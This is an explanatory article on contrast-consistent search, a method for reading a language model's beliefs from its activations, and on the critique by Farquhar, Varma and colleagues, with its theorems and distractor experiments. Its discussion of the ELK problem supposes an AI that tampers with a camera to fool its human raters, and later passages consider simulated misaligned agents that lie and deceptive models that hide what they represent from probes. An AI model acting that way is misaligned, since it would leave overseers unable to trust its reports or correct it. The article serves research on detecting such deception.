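# Vikrant Varma's critique of CCS and Collin Burns's latent knowledge program

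## What did Collin Burns's method do, and how well did it work?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for finding out what a language model takes to be true. It uses the model's activations, the numbers computed inside the network as it processes text, and needs no answers labelled by people. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that CCS picks up whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, which may or may not be knowledge. In a talk of the same name, Vikrant Varma attributed this to the many features besides truth that pass the method's consistency test. The dispute bears on whether people can check a model's statements against its own internal picture of the world when they cannot judge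 the statements themselves.

### The problem of latent knowledge

Researchers call the underlying problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced it with a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's defenses. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show afterwards. People rate how good the predicted footage looks, and the system carries out the sequence whose footage they rate highest.

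Some plans are far too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might end with the diamond gone and a tampered camera still showing it in place. To predict that camera's footage correctly, the predictor has to represent somewhere that the camera no longer shows the room. This is latent knowledge because it is in the network but can't be seen from the output alone.

The obvious remedy is to train an extra output, a "reporter", on questions that people can answer, and hope that it answers the rest honestly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training cannot tell apart. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the footage. As long as people label the training questions correctly, both reporters give the same answers, and they differ only when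 a plan fools the people watching. If people mislabel a few questions, the human simulator does better in training because it reproduces their mistakes.

So human labels are part of the difficulty, and this is why Collin Burns wanted a method without them. Burns and colleagues make the same complaint about ordinary training. A model that learns to imitate human text may repeat human errors, and a model that learns to write what people rate highly may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. They hoped instead to find truth by a property that it has and that few other things in a network have. (Burns also hoped that such a method would carry over to models that know more than their judges.)

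Burns and his co-authors had a more modest goal, in one respect, than Christiano and colleagues, who want a worst-case solution to ELK that holds however the predictor works inside. Burns's team took an average-case approach, treating ELK as an empirical question about the networks that training usually produces.

### How CCS works

CCS starts with a set of questions that each have two mutually exclusive answers. It writes out each question twice, once with each answer, to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For a movie review, the two texts might end in "positive" and "negative". Only one text in each pair is true, and CCS uses no labels showing which one.

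CCS then runs the language model on both texts and records its activations for each, usually at the last word. Here $x_i^+$ is the "yes" text of question $i$, $x_i^-$ is the "no" text, and $\phi(x)$ denotes the activations for text $x$. CCS does not change the model's weights.

The two sets of activations differ for a dull reason as well as an interesting one, since every $x_i^+$ ends in "Yes" and every $x_i^-$ in "No". Normalization is meant to take the dull difference out. It treats the two groups separately, subtracting each group's own mean $\mu$ and dividing by a measure of its spread $\sigma$:

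$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \frac{\phi(x_i^+)-\mu^+}{\sigma^+}, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \frac{\phi(x_i^-)-\mu^-}{\sigma^-}$$

Burns and colleagues describe the rescaling as less essential than the subtraction. Without the subtraction, a useless classifier could score perfectly by outputting 1 for anything ending in "Yes" and 0 for anything ending in "No". Its outputs would be consistent and confident on every question, even though they wouldn't depend on what the question was.

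Next comes the probe, a small classifier that CCS trains on the activations. It multiplies each normalized activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function:

$$p(x) = \sigma\left(\theta^{T}\tilde{\phi}(x) + b\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ without a superscript is the sigmoid, $\theta$ holds the weights and $b$ is the constant. The hope is that $p(x)$ will come to represent the probability that the text is true.

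CCS uses no labels, so it trains the probe to satisfy two constraints. The first, negation consistency, is that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. The consistency loss penalizes departures from this.

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x_i^+) - \left(1 - p(x_i^-)\right)\right]^2$$

A probe could satisfy that rule by answering 0.5 to everything, so a confidence loss pushes the smaller of the two probabilities toward zero.

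$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\left\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\right\}^2$$

Training minimizes the sum of the two, averaged over all the pairs. To answer a question afterwards, CCS averages the two estimates it has of "yes":

$$\tilde{p}(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(x_i^+) + \left(1 - p(x_i^-)\right)\right]$$

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". These add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so the probe is slightly inconsistent, with a consistency loss of (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller probability, 0.2² = 0.04. The averaged prediction is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which counts as a "yes". A probe that gives 0.5 to both texts has a consistency loss of 0 but a confidence loss of 0.25, five times the first probe's total loss. A probe that gives 0 to both has a confidence loss of 0 but a consistency loss of 1. CCS needs both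 terms because each of these last two probes would have no loss under one term alone.

Inverting the first probe makes it give 0.1 to "Yes" and 0.8 to "No". Its consistency loss is again 0.01 and its confidence loss is also 0.01, for a total of 0.02. That is lower than the 0.05 of the original probe, which got the cat question right. The inverted probe has a lower loss because the confidence term rewards low outputs for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues used a symmetrized version that removes this bias, but even then the two probes have equal losses. CCS sorts questions into two groups, and its loss doesn't determine which group is "yes".

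### What Burns and colleagues found in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, which covered sentiment, news topics, logical inference, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They phrased each task in about nine ways. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset, except for a small one from which they drew 500, then trained on 60% of the examples and tested on the rest.

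Burns and his coauthors mainly compared the method with zero-shot prompting, which asks the model and takes the answer word to which it gives the higher probability. They calibrated this baseline by moving its threshold until half the answers fell on each side, which added about five points. They also trained a probe by logistic regression on the true labels to serve as a ceiling. The table also includes a simpler unsupervised method from the same paper, which splits the examples along the top principal component, the direction in which they vary most.

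| Accuracy (%) | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Top principal component | Logistic regression, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |
| T0, left out of the mean | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |

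The main result is that CCS had a mean accuracy of 71.2%, four points higher than the 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot. The mean excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS's accuracy also depended much less on how the experimenters worded the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot.

The average gain of four points comes from very uneven results. T5 gained almost 13 points and RoBERTa lost two. Without T5, the mean gain over the other four models is under two points. CCS's 71.2% accuracy is also far below what a lie detector would need, and well below the 83.7% that a linear probe can reach with labels. Still, it was surprising in 2022 that a method with no labels and no access to the model's answers could compete at all with asking the model.

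For ELK, a method's accuracy on ordinary questions matters less than how it performs when the model's output is wrong. Burns and colleagues tried to induce wrong outputs by putting a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should keep answering badly, even if it internally represents the right answer. This seemed to work on UnifiedQA, where zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

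This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The other five models hardly reacted to the prefix, and GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy rose by three points, so for most of the models CCS had nothing to be robust against. Burns and colleagues add in a footnote that a prefix with *correct* answers had much the same effect. The prefix may therefore have confused UnifiedQA because it was strange, without giving it any reason to say false things. The result held when CCS used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that reads the text. When CCS used activations from the decoder, the part that writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as zero-shot accuracy did. Burns and colleagues list among the limitations that they had no case of a model actively deceiving anyone.

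A less well-known experiment in the appendix is better evidence that CCS finds more than what is in the model's output. Burns and his coauthors took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words, and put the answer word in the middle of the prompt, so that the output at the last word was unlikely to contain the answer. On Amazon reviews, using the output gave 71.6% accuracy, and CCS gave 93.7%. This is only one dataset and one model, and sentiment is an easy task, but the gap is large.

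They also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others. A probe trained on the Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same data. They inferred that models may have a task-independent representation of truth. But all ten datasets are question-answering benchmarks in a similar format. *Still no lie detector for language models*, which tested CCS and a supervised probe, reports that both fail to generalize "in very basic ways".

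### Whether the consistency loss did the work

CCS was appealing largely because its loss function seemed to use a rule of logic (a statement and its negation cannot both be true) to pick out truth from unlabeled numbers. The AI researcher Scott Emmons soon argued that the contrast pairs account for nearly all of the method's performance and the loss for very little.

Emmons's evidence came from the 2022 paper itself. One method in it takes the difference between the two normalized activations of each pair, uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most, and splits the questions at zero. It has no consistency loss. Emmons put the accuracy of this method and a second clustering method in the paper at 97 to 98% of CCS's. Farquhar and colleagues repeat the figure and say that their own experiments largely agree. The gap is even smaller in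 the current version of the 2022 paper, where PCA has 70.1% accuracy and CCS has 71.2%.

Ratios like these slightly overstate how well the simpler method does, because random guessing would already score 50%. Above that baseline, PCA gains 20.1 points and CCS gains 21.2, so PCA achieves about 95% of CCS's improvement. CCS leads by around three points on T5 and UnifiedQA and by twelve on T0, so its loss function may add something on some models. But the table gives little support to the idea that logical consistency was what made truth findable.

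There is a complication, which Emmons himself set out. PCA on the differences is not as innocent of logic as it looks. For any direction, let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the scores of the two texts in a pair. Normalization has made their averages zero, so the quantity that PCA maximizes is

$$\text{Var}(s^+ - s^-) = E\left[(s^+)^2\right] + E\left[(s^-)^2\right] - 2E\left[s^+s^-\right]$$

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which is a kind of confidence. The last term increases the total when the two scores have opposite signs, which is a kind of consistency. PCA therefore rewards roughly what the CCS loss rewards. Its results show that a standard statistical technique can nearly match CCS's accuracy once someone has built the contrast pairs, but not that consistency is irrelevant. Schouten and Bloem (2025) later argued that researchers had only partly understood the two-term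 objective. They recast CCS as an eigenproblem, the kind of equation that PCA also solves, which has an exact solution and needs no trial-and-error training. Their version performed about as well as the original.

### Where labels came back in

CCS probes are trained without labels, but their evaluation uses them. The loss doesn't identify which group of answers is "yes", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test set and kept the higher accuracy, which they mention in one sentence. This in effect uses the test labels to choose which side of the probe counts as "true", so a CCS probe can never score below 50%, while zero-shot prompting can.

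For a probe that guesses at random, the advantage is small, about two points on 400 independent questions. The more serious problem is that someone using a model that knows more than they do would have no test labels for making the choice. The paper's appendix outlines a possible solution. If statements A and B fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so "A and B" must be false, and whichever group contains "A and B" is the false one. This works only if the model handles "and" properly, and the 2022 experiments did not include it. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used this kind of conjunctive logic in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

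Labels entered in a second place too. The experimenters had balanced every dataset, so that each answer was right half the time. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that unbalanced training data can make the method fail, and the normalization step suggests one reason. Say that truth adds 1 to some activation and falsehood subtracts 1, and that "yes" is right for 90 questions in 100. The mean of the "yes" texts is then 0.8 and that of the "no" texts −0.8. Before normalization the two texts in any pair were 2 apart. After the means come off, they are only 0.4 apart for the 90 questions, and 3.6 apart for the other ten. Normalization has subtracted most of the truth along with the answer word, and in a real network a gap of 0.4 may vanish in the noise. (Calibrated zero-shot, which forces an even split, also profits from balanced data,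 so the comparison between the two methods is fairer than either one's absolute score.)

Fabien Roger tested probes with random weights and no training. He used the test labels to choose which side counted as true, as before, and found an average accuracy of about 75% on some of the easier datasets. Where a model separates right answers from wrong ones sharply, even an arbitrary direction will probably separate them slightly, and the labels then determine the sign. 50% is therefore the wrong baseline for CCS, and Farquhar and colleagues adopted Roger's random probe as a baseline in their own experiments. Burns fairly replied that going from 75% to 95% in the best cases still cuts the error to a fifth.

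Roger also found that a CCS probe's loss on held-out questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text. Probes with losses this high often got the answer right while calling both texts in a pair true, or both false, so their accuracy cannot have come from the consistency that defines the method. On GPT-J, CCS's accuracy dropped when he added a few words such as "That's right!" after the answer, at least in the last layer, where logistic regression still found the information.

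He also ran CCS repeatedly, each time preventing the probe from using any direction it had already found. Twenty rounds gave twenty mutually perpendicular directions, and accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that CCS finds one truth-like feature among many, and that picking out the model's own beliefs might be hard. Burns argued that many different planes can separate two well-separated clusters in a space of a thousand or more dimensions, so all twenty probes might be dividing the statements into the same two groups. He wanted to know how often the probes gave different answers, which the angles between their directions don't determine.

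## Why did Varma and his colleagues conclude that CCS does not find knowledge?

Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model besides its knowledge would be consistent in the way CCS requires. Farquhar and colleagues disputed this with two theorems and several experiments. The theorems show that the CCS loss can be as low for an arbitrary way of sorting the questions as for the right answers. In the experiments, CCS often detected a random word or a fictional character's opinion that the experimenters had put in the prompt.

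### Two theorems about the loss

The first theorem says that every yes-no labeling of the questions has a probe with zero loss. Let $h(q_i)$ be 0 or 1 according to any rule at all, such as the right answer or the toss of a coin. Now take the probe that gives $h$ to the "yes" text and the opposite to the "no" text:

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

The two outputs always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is also zero. The averaged prediction is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 where $h$ is 1 and (0 + 0)/2 = 0 where $h$ is 0, so the probe answers every question according to the rule. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, gave an example in a 2024 interview with Varma: a rule that answers "Are cats mammals?" according to whether Tony Abbott is the prime minister of Australia. A thousand questions have $2^{1000}$ (about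 $10^{301}$) possible labelings, and each labeling has a zero-loss probe.

A real CCS probe ends in a sigmoid and never outputs exactly 0 or 1. The second theorem covers probes with any outputs. Start with any probe $p$, and let $f_p(q_i)$ be its answer to question $i$. Then choose any other labeling $g$, and wherever the two disagree, replace both of the probe's outputs with one minus the output:

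$$p'(x_i^{\pm}) = \begin{cases} p(x_i^{\pm}) & \text{if } f_p(q_i) = g(q_i) \\ 1 - p(x_i^{\pm}) & \text{if } f_p(q_i) \neq g(q_i) \end{cases}$$

The new probe answers according to $g$ and has the same loss as the original. (The published proof has a small error where the averaged prediction is exactly 0.5, but this makes no practical difference.) The theorem allows "yes" and "no" to be swapped on individual questions, not just on all of them at once, so the loss does not determine the answer to any question.

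The theorem needs the symmetrized loss, because the original one favors low outputs. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues use, the confidence loss depends on how far each output is from the nearer of 0 and 1. It is the square of the smaller distance:

$$d(x) = \min\{p(x),\, 1-p(x)\}, \qquad L_{\text{sym}} = \left(\min\{d(x_i^+),\, d(x_i^-)\}\right)^2$$

Flipping a pair doesn't change either probability's distance from the nearer of 0 and 1. It also doesn't change the consistency loss, which is the square of $p(x_i^+) + p(x_i^-) - 1$, because flipping only changes the sign of that expression. For example, the pair 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss stays at 0.01 and the smaller distance stays at 0.1, so the symmetrized loss stays at 0.02. The original loss would fall from 0.05 to 0.02, so the second theorem fails for it, though the first theorem holds for both losses.

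The theorems prove that these probes exist as functions, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. In an online discussion of the proofs, the team replied that the burden of proof should lie with the other side, since nobody had given a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to find knowledge and little else. This seems fair as far as the theory goes. Linearity is also a weak constraint on a small training set, because a linear function with more weights than there are training texts can usually produce almost any pattern of answers to them.

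The probe that CCS finds then depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a training procedure to favor some solutions over others that fit equally well. In defense of CCS, Filan suggested that most of what a sentence conveys is its content, so whether that content is true might well be the most prominent feature in the activations. Varma accepted that this could hold for many simple statements. Whether truth is actually the most prominent feature is an empirical question.

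### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues tested three models: T5-11B, which the 2022 paper also used; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions; and Chinchilla, a larger model with 70 billion parameters. They used three datasets from the 2022 paper: IMDb movie reviews, BoolQ reading-comprehension questions and DBpedia topic labels. They compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, a standard algorithm that here sorts the differences between the two texts' activations into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss. Their ceiling was again logistic regression with labels, but they scored it on its own training data, so a high ceiling is weak evidence that the model represents the answer.

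The first experiment added a distractor, a feature unrelated to the right answer. The experimenters put "Banana" after the answer word in both texts of the pair for a random half of the movie reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. On Chinchilla, all three methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding them reduced accuracy on sentiment to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means instead separated the Banana reviews from the Shed reviews, and so did a substantial number of the CCS probes, with 100% accuracy.

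Other CCS probes matched neither the word nor the sentiment. Varma told Filan he wished he knew what those probes had found. He also thought the probes with lower losses followed the distractor. If so, keeping the lowest-loss run, as Burns and colleagues did, would have made the result worse.

The effect was less uniform across other models and datasets. T5-11B showed a similar pattern on the movie reviews and BoolQ, with lower accuracies. On DBpedia, PCA and k-means still found the right topics in Chinchilla's activations, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the word. The instruction-tuned T5 was less affected by the distractor, though some of its CCS probes also found the word. Varma attributes the effect to Chinchilla being a fairly weak model without instruction tuning, whose predictions a stray word can disrupt. He expects instruction-tuned models to be harder to distract.

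The design also makes the distractor about as prominent as it could be, because the experimenters read the activations at the last token, and the last word in these prompts is "Banana" or "Shed". The prompts they used for comparison had no extra word, rather than all ending in the same one. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from reading the activations after the answer, which had already hurt CCS in Fabien Roger's tests on GPT-J. But that can't explain why the methods sorted the reviews by the random word. Farquhar and colleagues admit that such a drastic feature is unlikely in a real dataset. They worry about subtler patterns that nobody notices, such as whether a question begins with "What" or "Why".

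### How a linear probe can detect a word in both texts

Sam Marks, a researcher who had studied how language models represent true and false statements, questioned online whether the result was possible. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" would give 1 to both, and its consistency loss would be at its maximum.

Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, answered that CCS had learned a different probe, the one from the first theorem. Its output depends on the random word and the answer word together:

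| End of the text | Simple "Banana" detector | Probe from the first theorem |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 1 |

The right-hand column is an exclusive-or (XOR), a function whose output depends on whether two yes-no properties match. Its outputs in each pair add up to one, and after averaging, the probe classifies every Banana review as "yes" and every Shed review as "no".

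But a linear function can't compute an exclusive-or from the two properties. Suppose the score is $aD + bA + c$, where $D$ is +1 for Banana and −1 for Shed, and $A$ is +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative". The first and last rows must have positive scores, and the middle two must have negative scores. But each pair of scores adds up to $2c$, which can't be both positive and negative. So the language model must have computed the exclusive-or and stored it along a separate direction.

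Shah said that models really do represent the exclusive-or of two properties along its own direction. With that direction and one for each property, later layers can compute any yes-no function of the two with a linear operation, which might be useful enough for training to produce the extra direction. Normalization doesn't remove it, because the "positive" and "negative" texts are each half Banana and half Shed, so the exclusive-or averages to zero in both groups. Shah added that stronger normalization would probably break CCS, because the feature CCS is supposed to find has the same form. Whether "the sentiment is positive" is true depends on whether the answer word matches the review.

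Marks thought this would be shocking as a general fact about language models. If it were true, a model that tracks $N$ features would have about $2^N$ combinations to store, and ordinary probes should generalize badly. If someone trains a probe for one property while a second property stays fixed, the first property and its exclusive-or with the second look the same in training but differ once the second changes. Shah replied that he was not claiming it always holds, and called the wider pattern speculation. He said the team had seen it in unpublished plots of the activations.

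Marks then ran experiments that he expected to prove Shah wrong. He gave LLaMA-2-13B simple statements about which country a city is in, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each at random. Linear probes trained with labels detected the exclusive-or of the name and the word "not" with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, although a model has no evident use for it. They still did so after he centered the negated and unnegated statements separately, much as CCS does with its two groups. He got the same result with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", and wrote that Shah had been right.

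One possible explanation was that any large network contains such combinations by accident. Marks tested this by shuffling the model's weights, and the exclusive-or of the name and "not" was no longer readable. When Filan later asked whether a randomly initialized network would also yield a Banana probe, Varma said it was plausible but that the team hadn't checked. Marks's test counts against it. Varma prefers the term "entanglement", meaning that a model that has read "Banana" and a claim about the review does some computation involving both, which subtracting an average can't undo.

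Some doubts remain. A commenter who tried the test on Amazon reviews with another model got at most 75%, which a probe can reach without any exclusive-or direction. Marks himself found no explanation that satisfied him. He also found the exclusive-or hard to see in the data. It became visible only from about the sixth principal component on, while the name lay along the third and the word "not" along the first. This is compatible with the Banana experiment, where the exclusive-or was prominent enough to displace sentiment. PCA on the differences never uses the plain Banana direction, which cancels when one text's activations are subtracted from the other's, and normalization removes the answer word. That leaves features that depend on both Banana and the answer word, and among these the distractor competes directly with the truth.

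### Alice's opinions

The second experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on movie reviews whose answers everyone copies. The experimenters followed each review with a sentence giving Alice's opinion, chosen at random, and then "What do you think? I think it is" with the answer word. On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly in every layer examined. CCS did this much more consistently across seeds than in the first experiment. One mention of Alice's opinion was enough to produce the effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but in the instruction-tuned T5, it became clear only after about five.

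Farquhar and colleagues concede in a footnote that the probe may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the answer word at the end, which would have nothing to do with her beliefs.

The third experiment avoids this problem because Alice gives no opinion on the question being tested. The prompt shows her choosing the topics of three short texts. She gets the album right and both companies wrong, and the prompt describes her as an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company". The experiment then tests the probes on a fourth text. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave the same wrong answers about companies as Alice, though they did well on every other topic. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

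This experiment is the most interesting and the least secure. PCA and k-means kept high accuracy on companies. The instruction-tuned T5 was accurate on all topics with either prompt, and the probes on T5-11B seem mostly to have learned whether a text was about a company, even without the anti-capitalist Alice. The wording is also a problem, because each text ends by stating which choice "Alice says", so a probe that tracked the literal truth of that last line should follow Alice.

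Both prompts also push the model toward writing Alice's answer next. Varma granted this when Filan asked how much depended on presenting her as an expert. He said it is always unclear whether a CCS probe reflects knowledge or whatever the model is computing to predict the next token, and that CCS would have to beat zero-shot prompting by a wide margin to rule out the second. The 2022 result on DeBERTa and Amazon reviews is one case with such a margin. This ambiguity weakens the claim that CCS reads out a simulated character's beliefs, as does the team's unsuccessful attempt to show the same with political beliefs. But the next-token explanation doesn't help CCS much, because the method was supposed to recover the truth when the output is misleading, and a probe that tracks the next token fails in those cases.

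### Prompt wording and agreement with simpler methods

The fourth experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from models, with three plausible prompts and no added distractor. One prompt asked whether an answer was true or false. Another began by describing a Professor Smith, instructed to interpret questions literally and avoid myths, and the third gave the same instructions without the professor. On Chinchilla, the plain prompt gave poor accuracy and the other two did better, especially with PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the other two models, and T5-11B was mostly at chance.

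Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for detecting knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions. This argument is a little hasty, because an instruction to think literally may change what the model computes, and therefore what knowledge there is to detect. Their more practical point holds either way. They could identify the better prompt only by using TruthfulQA's labels, and CCS is meant to work without labels.

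Finally, they compared the answers of CCS and PCA question by question. Two independent methods with accuracies $a$ and $b$ should agree on a share $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$ of the questions, which is 68% if both are right 80% of the time. CCS and PCA agreed more often than this in every case. Farquhar and colleagues take this as support for Scott Emmons's view that the consistency loss does little. But this is weak evidence, since any two methods that find the right answers will tend to fail on the same hard questions. The accuracies are stronger evidence. On Chinchilla, PCA and k-means did about as well as CCS or better, and varied less from seed to seed. The methods differed most clearly in the anti-capitalist experiment, where CCS, the method with the explicit consistency loss, followed Alice more often.

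## Does the critique undermine the wider search for a model's own beliefs?

In December 2022, Burns called CCS a prototype for reading a model's beliefs and sketched a larger plan in which something like it would be one component. The critique damages CCS much more than it damages the plan, which concerns future models that know more than people do. But the critique removes most of the support that CCS seemed to give the plan, and its argument about simulated agents is a serious objection to the plan itself.

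### Burns's plan

Burns imagined a language model that learns to predict news articles from their dates well enough to predict future news. Such a model would understand the world better than its developers do, and they would have no way to read out what it knows. A method without labels avoids the errors of human judges, and nothing about the method changes when the model surpasses them. Burns therefore thought that its success on questions people can answer would be some evidence of how it would do on questions they can't.

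Burns acknowledged the weak point in this argument. Current models learn from human text, so they may represent only what a human would say is true, while a future model might also represent what the model itself takes to be true. He wrote that the 2022 paper did not show that anyone could tell these two apart. It also did not show that current models have beliefs in a meaningful sense.

The plan requires a future model to represent whether a statement is true even when no person knows. Burns's argument for expecting this starts from a prompt full of very hard questions with correct answers. A good predictor that knows the answer to the next question should continue with a correct one, and to do that it has to keep track of whether the text so far is true. He put 75 to 80% on this working, possibly with some changes to how developers prompt or train the model. The rest of the plan consists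 of four hypotheses:

1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. On a random question it may be useful to compute whether an answer is true and whether a person would think so, but hardly ever whether Bill Gates would.
2. Researchers can find all of these features, for example by running CCS once and then searching for another low-loss feature that is uncorrelated with the first.
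3. One of the features is the model's own belief.
4. Researchers can pick out that feature without labels.

Choosing one of $N$ candidates takes $\log_2 N$ bits of information. Burns expected to need 1 to 3 bits, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, and thought that even 10 bits (1,024 candidates) probably wouldn't be very different.

Burns proposed a test for the case where the only two candidates are the model's belief and what a human would say. It uses questions that only the model can answer. The human feature should be near 50/50 on these, while the model's belief should be confident. The CCS loss would already help separate the two. A pair of outputs at 0.5 has a confidence loss of 0.25, so if people can't answer a fifth of the training questions, a probe that follows the human feature has an average loss of at least 0.05. A probe that follows a confident belief avoids that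 penalty.

A commenter objected that a simulated human could be confident and wrong, especially where people think they have seen all the evidence. Burns answered that researchers choose the test questions, so they can pick ones people have no opinion on. The commenter agreed that this might work. Burns's answer assumes that a confident output is a sign of knowledge, and Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They mixed mathematics problems with political questions that have no factual answer, and the unsupervised methods were often at least as confident on the political questions as on the mathematics.

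Burns also considered a harder case, in which the model represents what a misaligned AI would say. Researchers might find both this feature and the model's belief without knowing which is which. The simulated AI lies wherever the two disagree. Burns conjectured that the simulated AI would have to keep track of its lies, so its representations should predict the disagreements better than those of the honest feature would. He called this a very rough sketch.

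In this average-case plan, Burns assumed that the model doesn't try to hide what it represents. Commenters pointed out that a deceptive model might keep only a simulated human's beliefs in its activations. They added that a method that relies on regularities networks happen to have would probably fail if developers trained a model against it. Burns accepted the second point, but thought that even a fragile method might provide something like an honest superhuman oracle.

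### The simulated-agents argument

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues dispute each step of the plan. They expect the models behind superintelligent agents to simulate many other agents, some also superintelligent, and to represent those agents' knowledge much as they represent their own. A model could simulate an enormous number of agents, because networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap (superposition). Every simulated agent who believes a statement also disbelieves its negation, so consistency can't be used to distinguish these agents' beliefs from the model's own.

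Finding all the features would also be hard because some may appear only with particular prompts, as the team's experiments with prompt wording suggest, and the model's own belief could be one of these. Farquhar and colleagues name this as a central disagreement with the CCS authors. They see no evidence that CCS has recovered a model's own knowledge, because a simulated agent who mostly agrees with the human raters would produce the same accuracy. Burns commented on drafts of their paper.

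His test with unanswerable questions rules out only agents who know as little as people do. A misaligned superintelligence could probably simulate an aligned one well, and the simulated agent would answer hard questions just as confidently. The most difficult case is an agent exactly like the model except that it is wrong about the one point under investigation. A model could plausibly simulate such an agent, because working out what would follow if you were wrong is an ordinary part of reasoning. The agent agrees with the model on every other question, so no test on those questions can distinguish them. Asking only for true predictions, instead of the model's "own" beliefs, doesn't solve the problem, since the simulated agents may differ on exactly the predictions that matter.

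This argument is convincing about the worst case, though not entirely new, since Christiano and colleagues warned in 2021 that a dishonest reporter could keep its answers consistent. It is less decisive about the average case, because Burns's hypothesis concerns what a model *consistently* represents. A model that can represent being wrong about any statement doesn't necessarily do so every time it processes one, and a probe trained on a thousand questions needs a feature that is present for most of them. The experiments with Alice don't settle this either, because Burns had made an exception for people mentioned in the prompt.

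One commenter on Burns's plan suggested using logical constraints beyond negation. For example, a probe that classifies both $P$ and "$P$ implies $Q$" as true should also classify $Q$ as true. A capable model benefits more from removing contradictions from its own beliefs than from the beliefs it simulates, so its own beliefs might be the most consistent feature. This is probably the best reply to the simulated-agents argument. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that even a superintelligence would have mostly coherent beliefs, because coherent probabilities take an enormous amount of computation. But the commenter's idea only requires a model's own beliefs to be more consistent than the ones it simulates.

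### How many truth-like features there could be

Fabien Roger thought that even 1,024 candidates was far too optimistic, and gave a simple example. Suppose a model represents $d$ unrelated facts, each along its own axis, so that the text asserting fact $i$ has the activation $e_i$ (a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere) and its negation has $-e_i$. Now take any direction $\theta$ whose entries are all 1 or −1:

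$$\theta \cdot e_i = \theta_i = \pm 1, \qquad \theta \cdot (-e_i) = -\theta_i$$

The two scores in each pair are always opposite. Scaling $\theta$ up pushes the probe's outputs toward 0 and 1, which makes the CCS loss as small as we like. There are $2^d$ such directions, so with a thousand facts, picking the right one would take 1,000 bits rather than three. Each direction also sorts the facts differently, so Burns can't say of these directions, as he did of Roger's twenty perpendicular probes, that they may all divide the statements in the same way. Linear probes can express every possible labeling in this example, but the critics' theorems did not establish that for real networks.

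Roger thought this exact encoding was unlikely. He expected real networks to represent groups of facts, such as the claims that Democrats accept and Republicans reject. If truth later became useful to the network, it could select the right combination of groups instead of computing truth from scratch. With a few hundred groups, specifying that combination would still take hundreds of bits.

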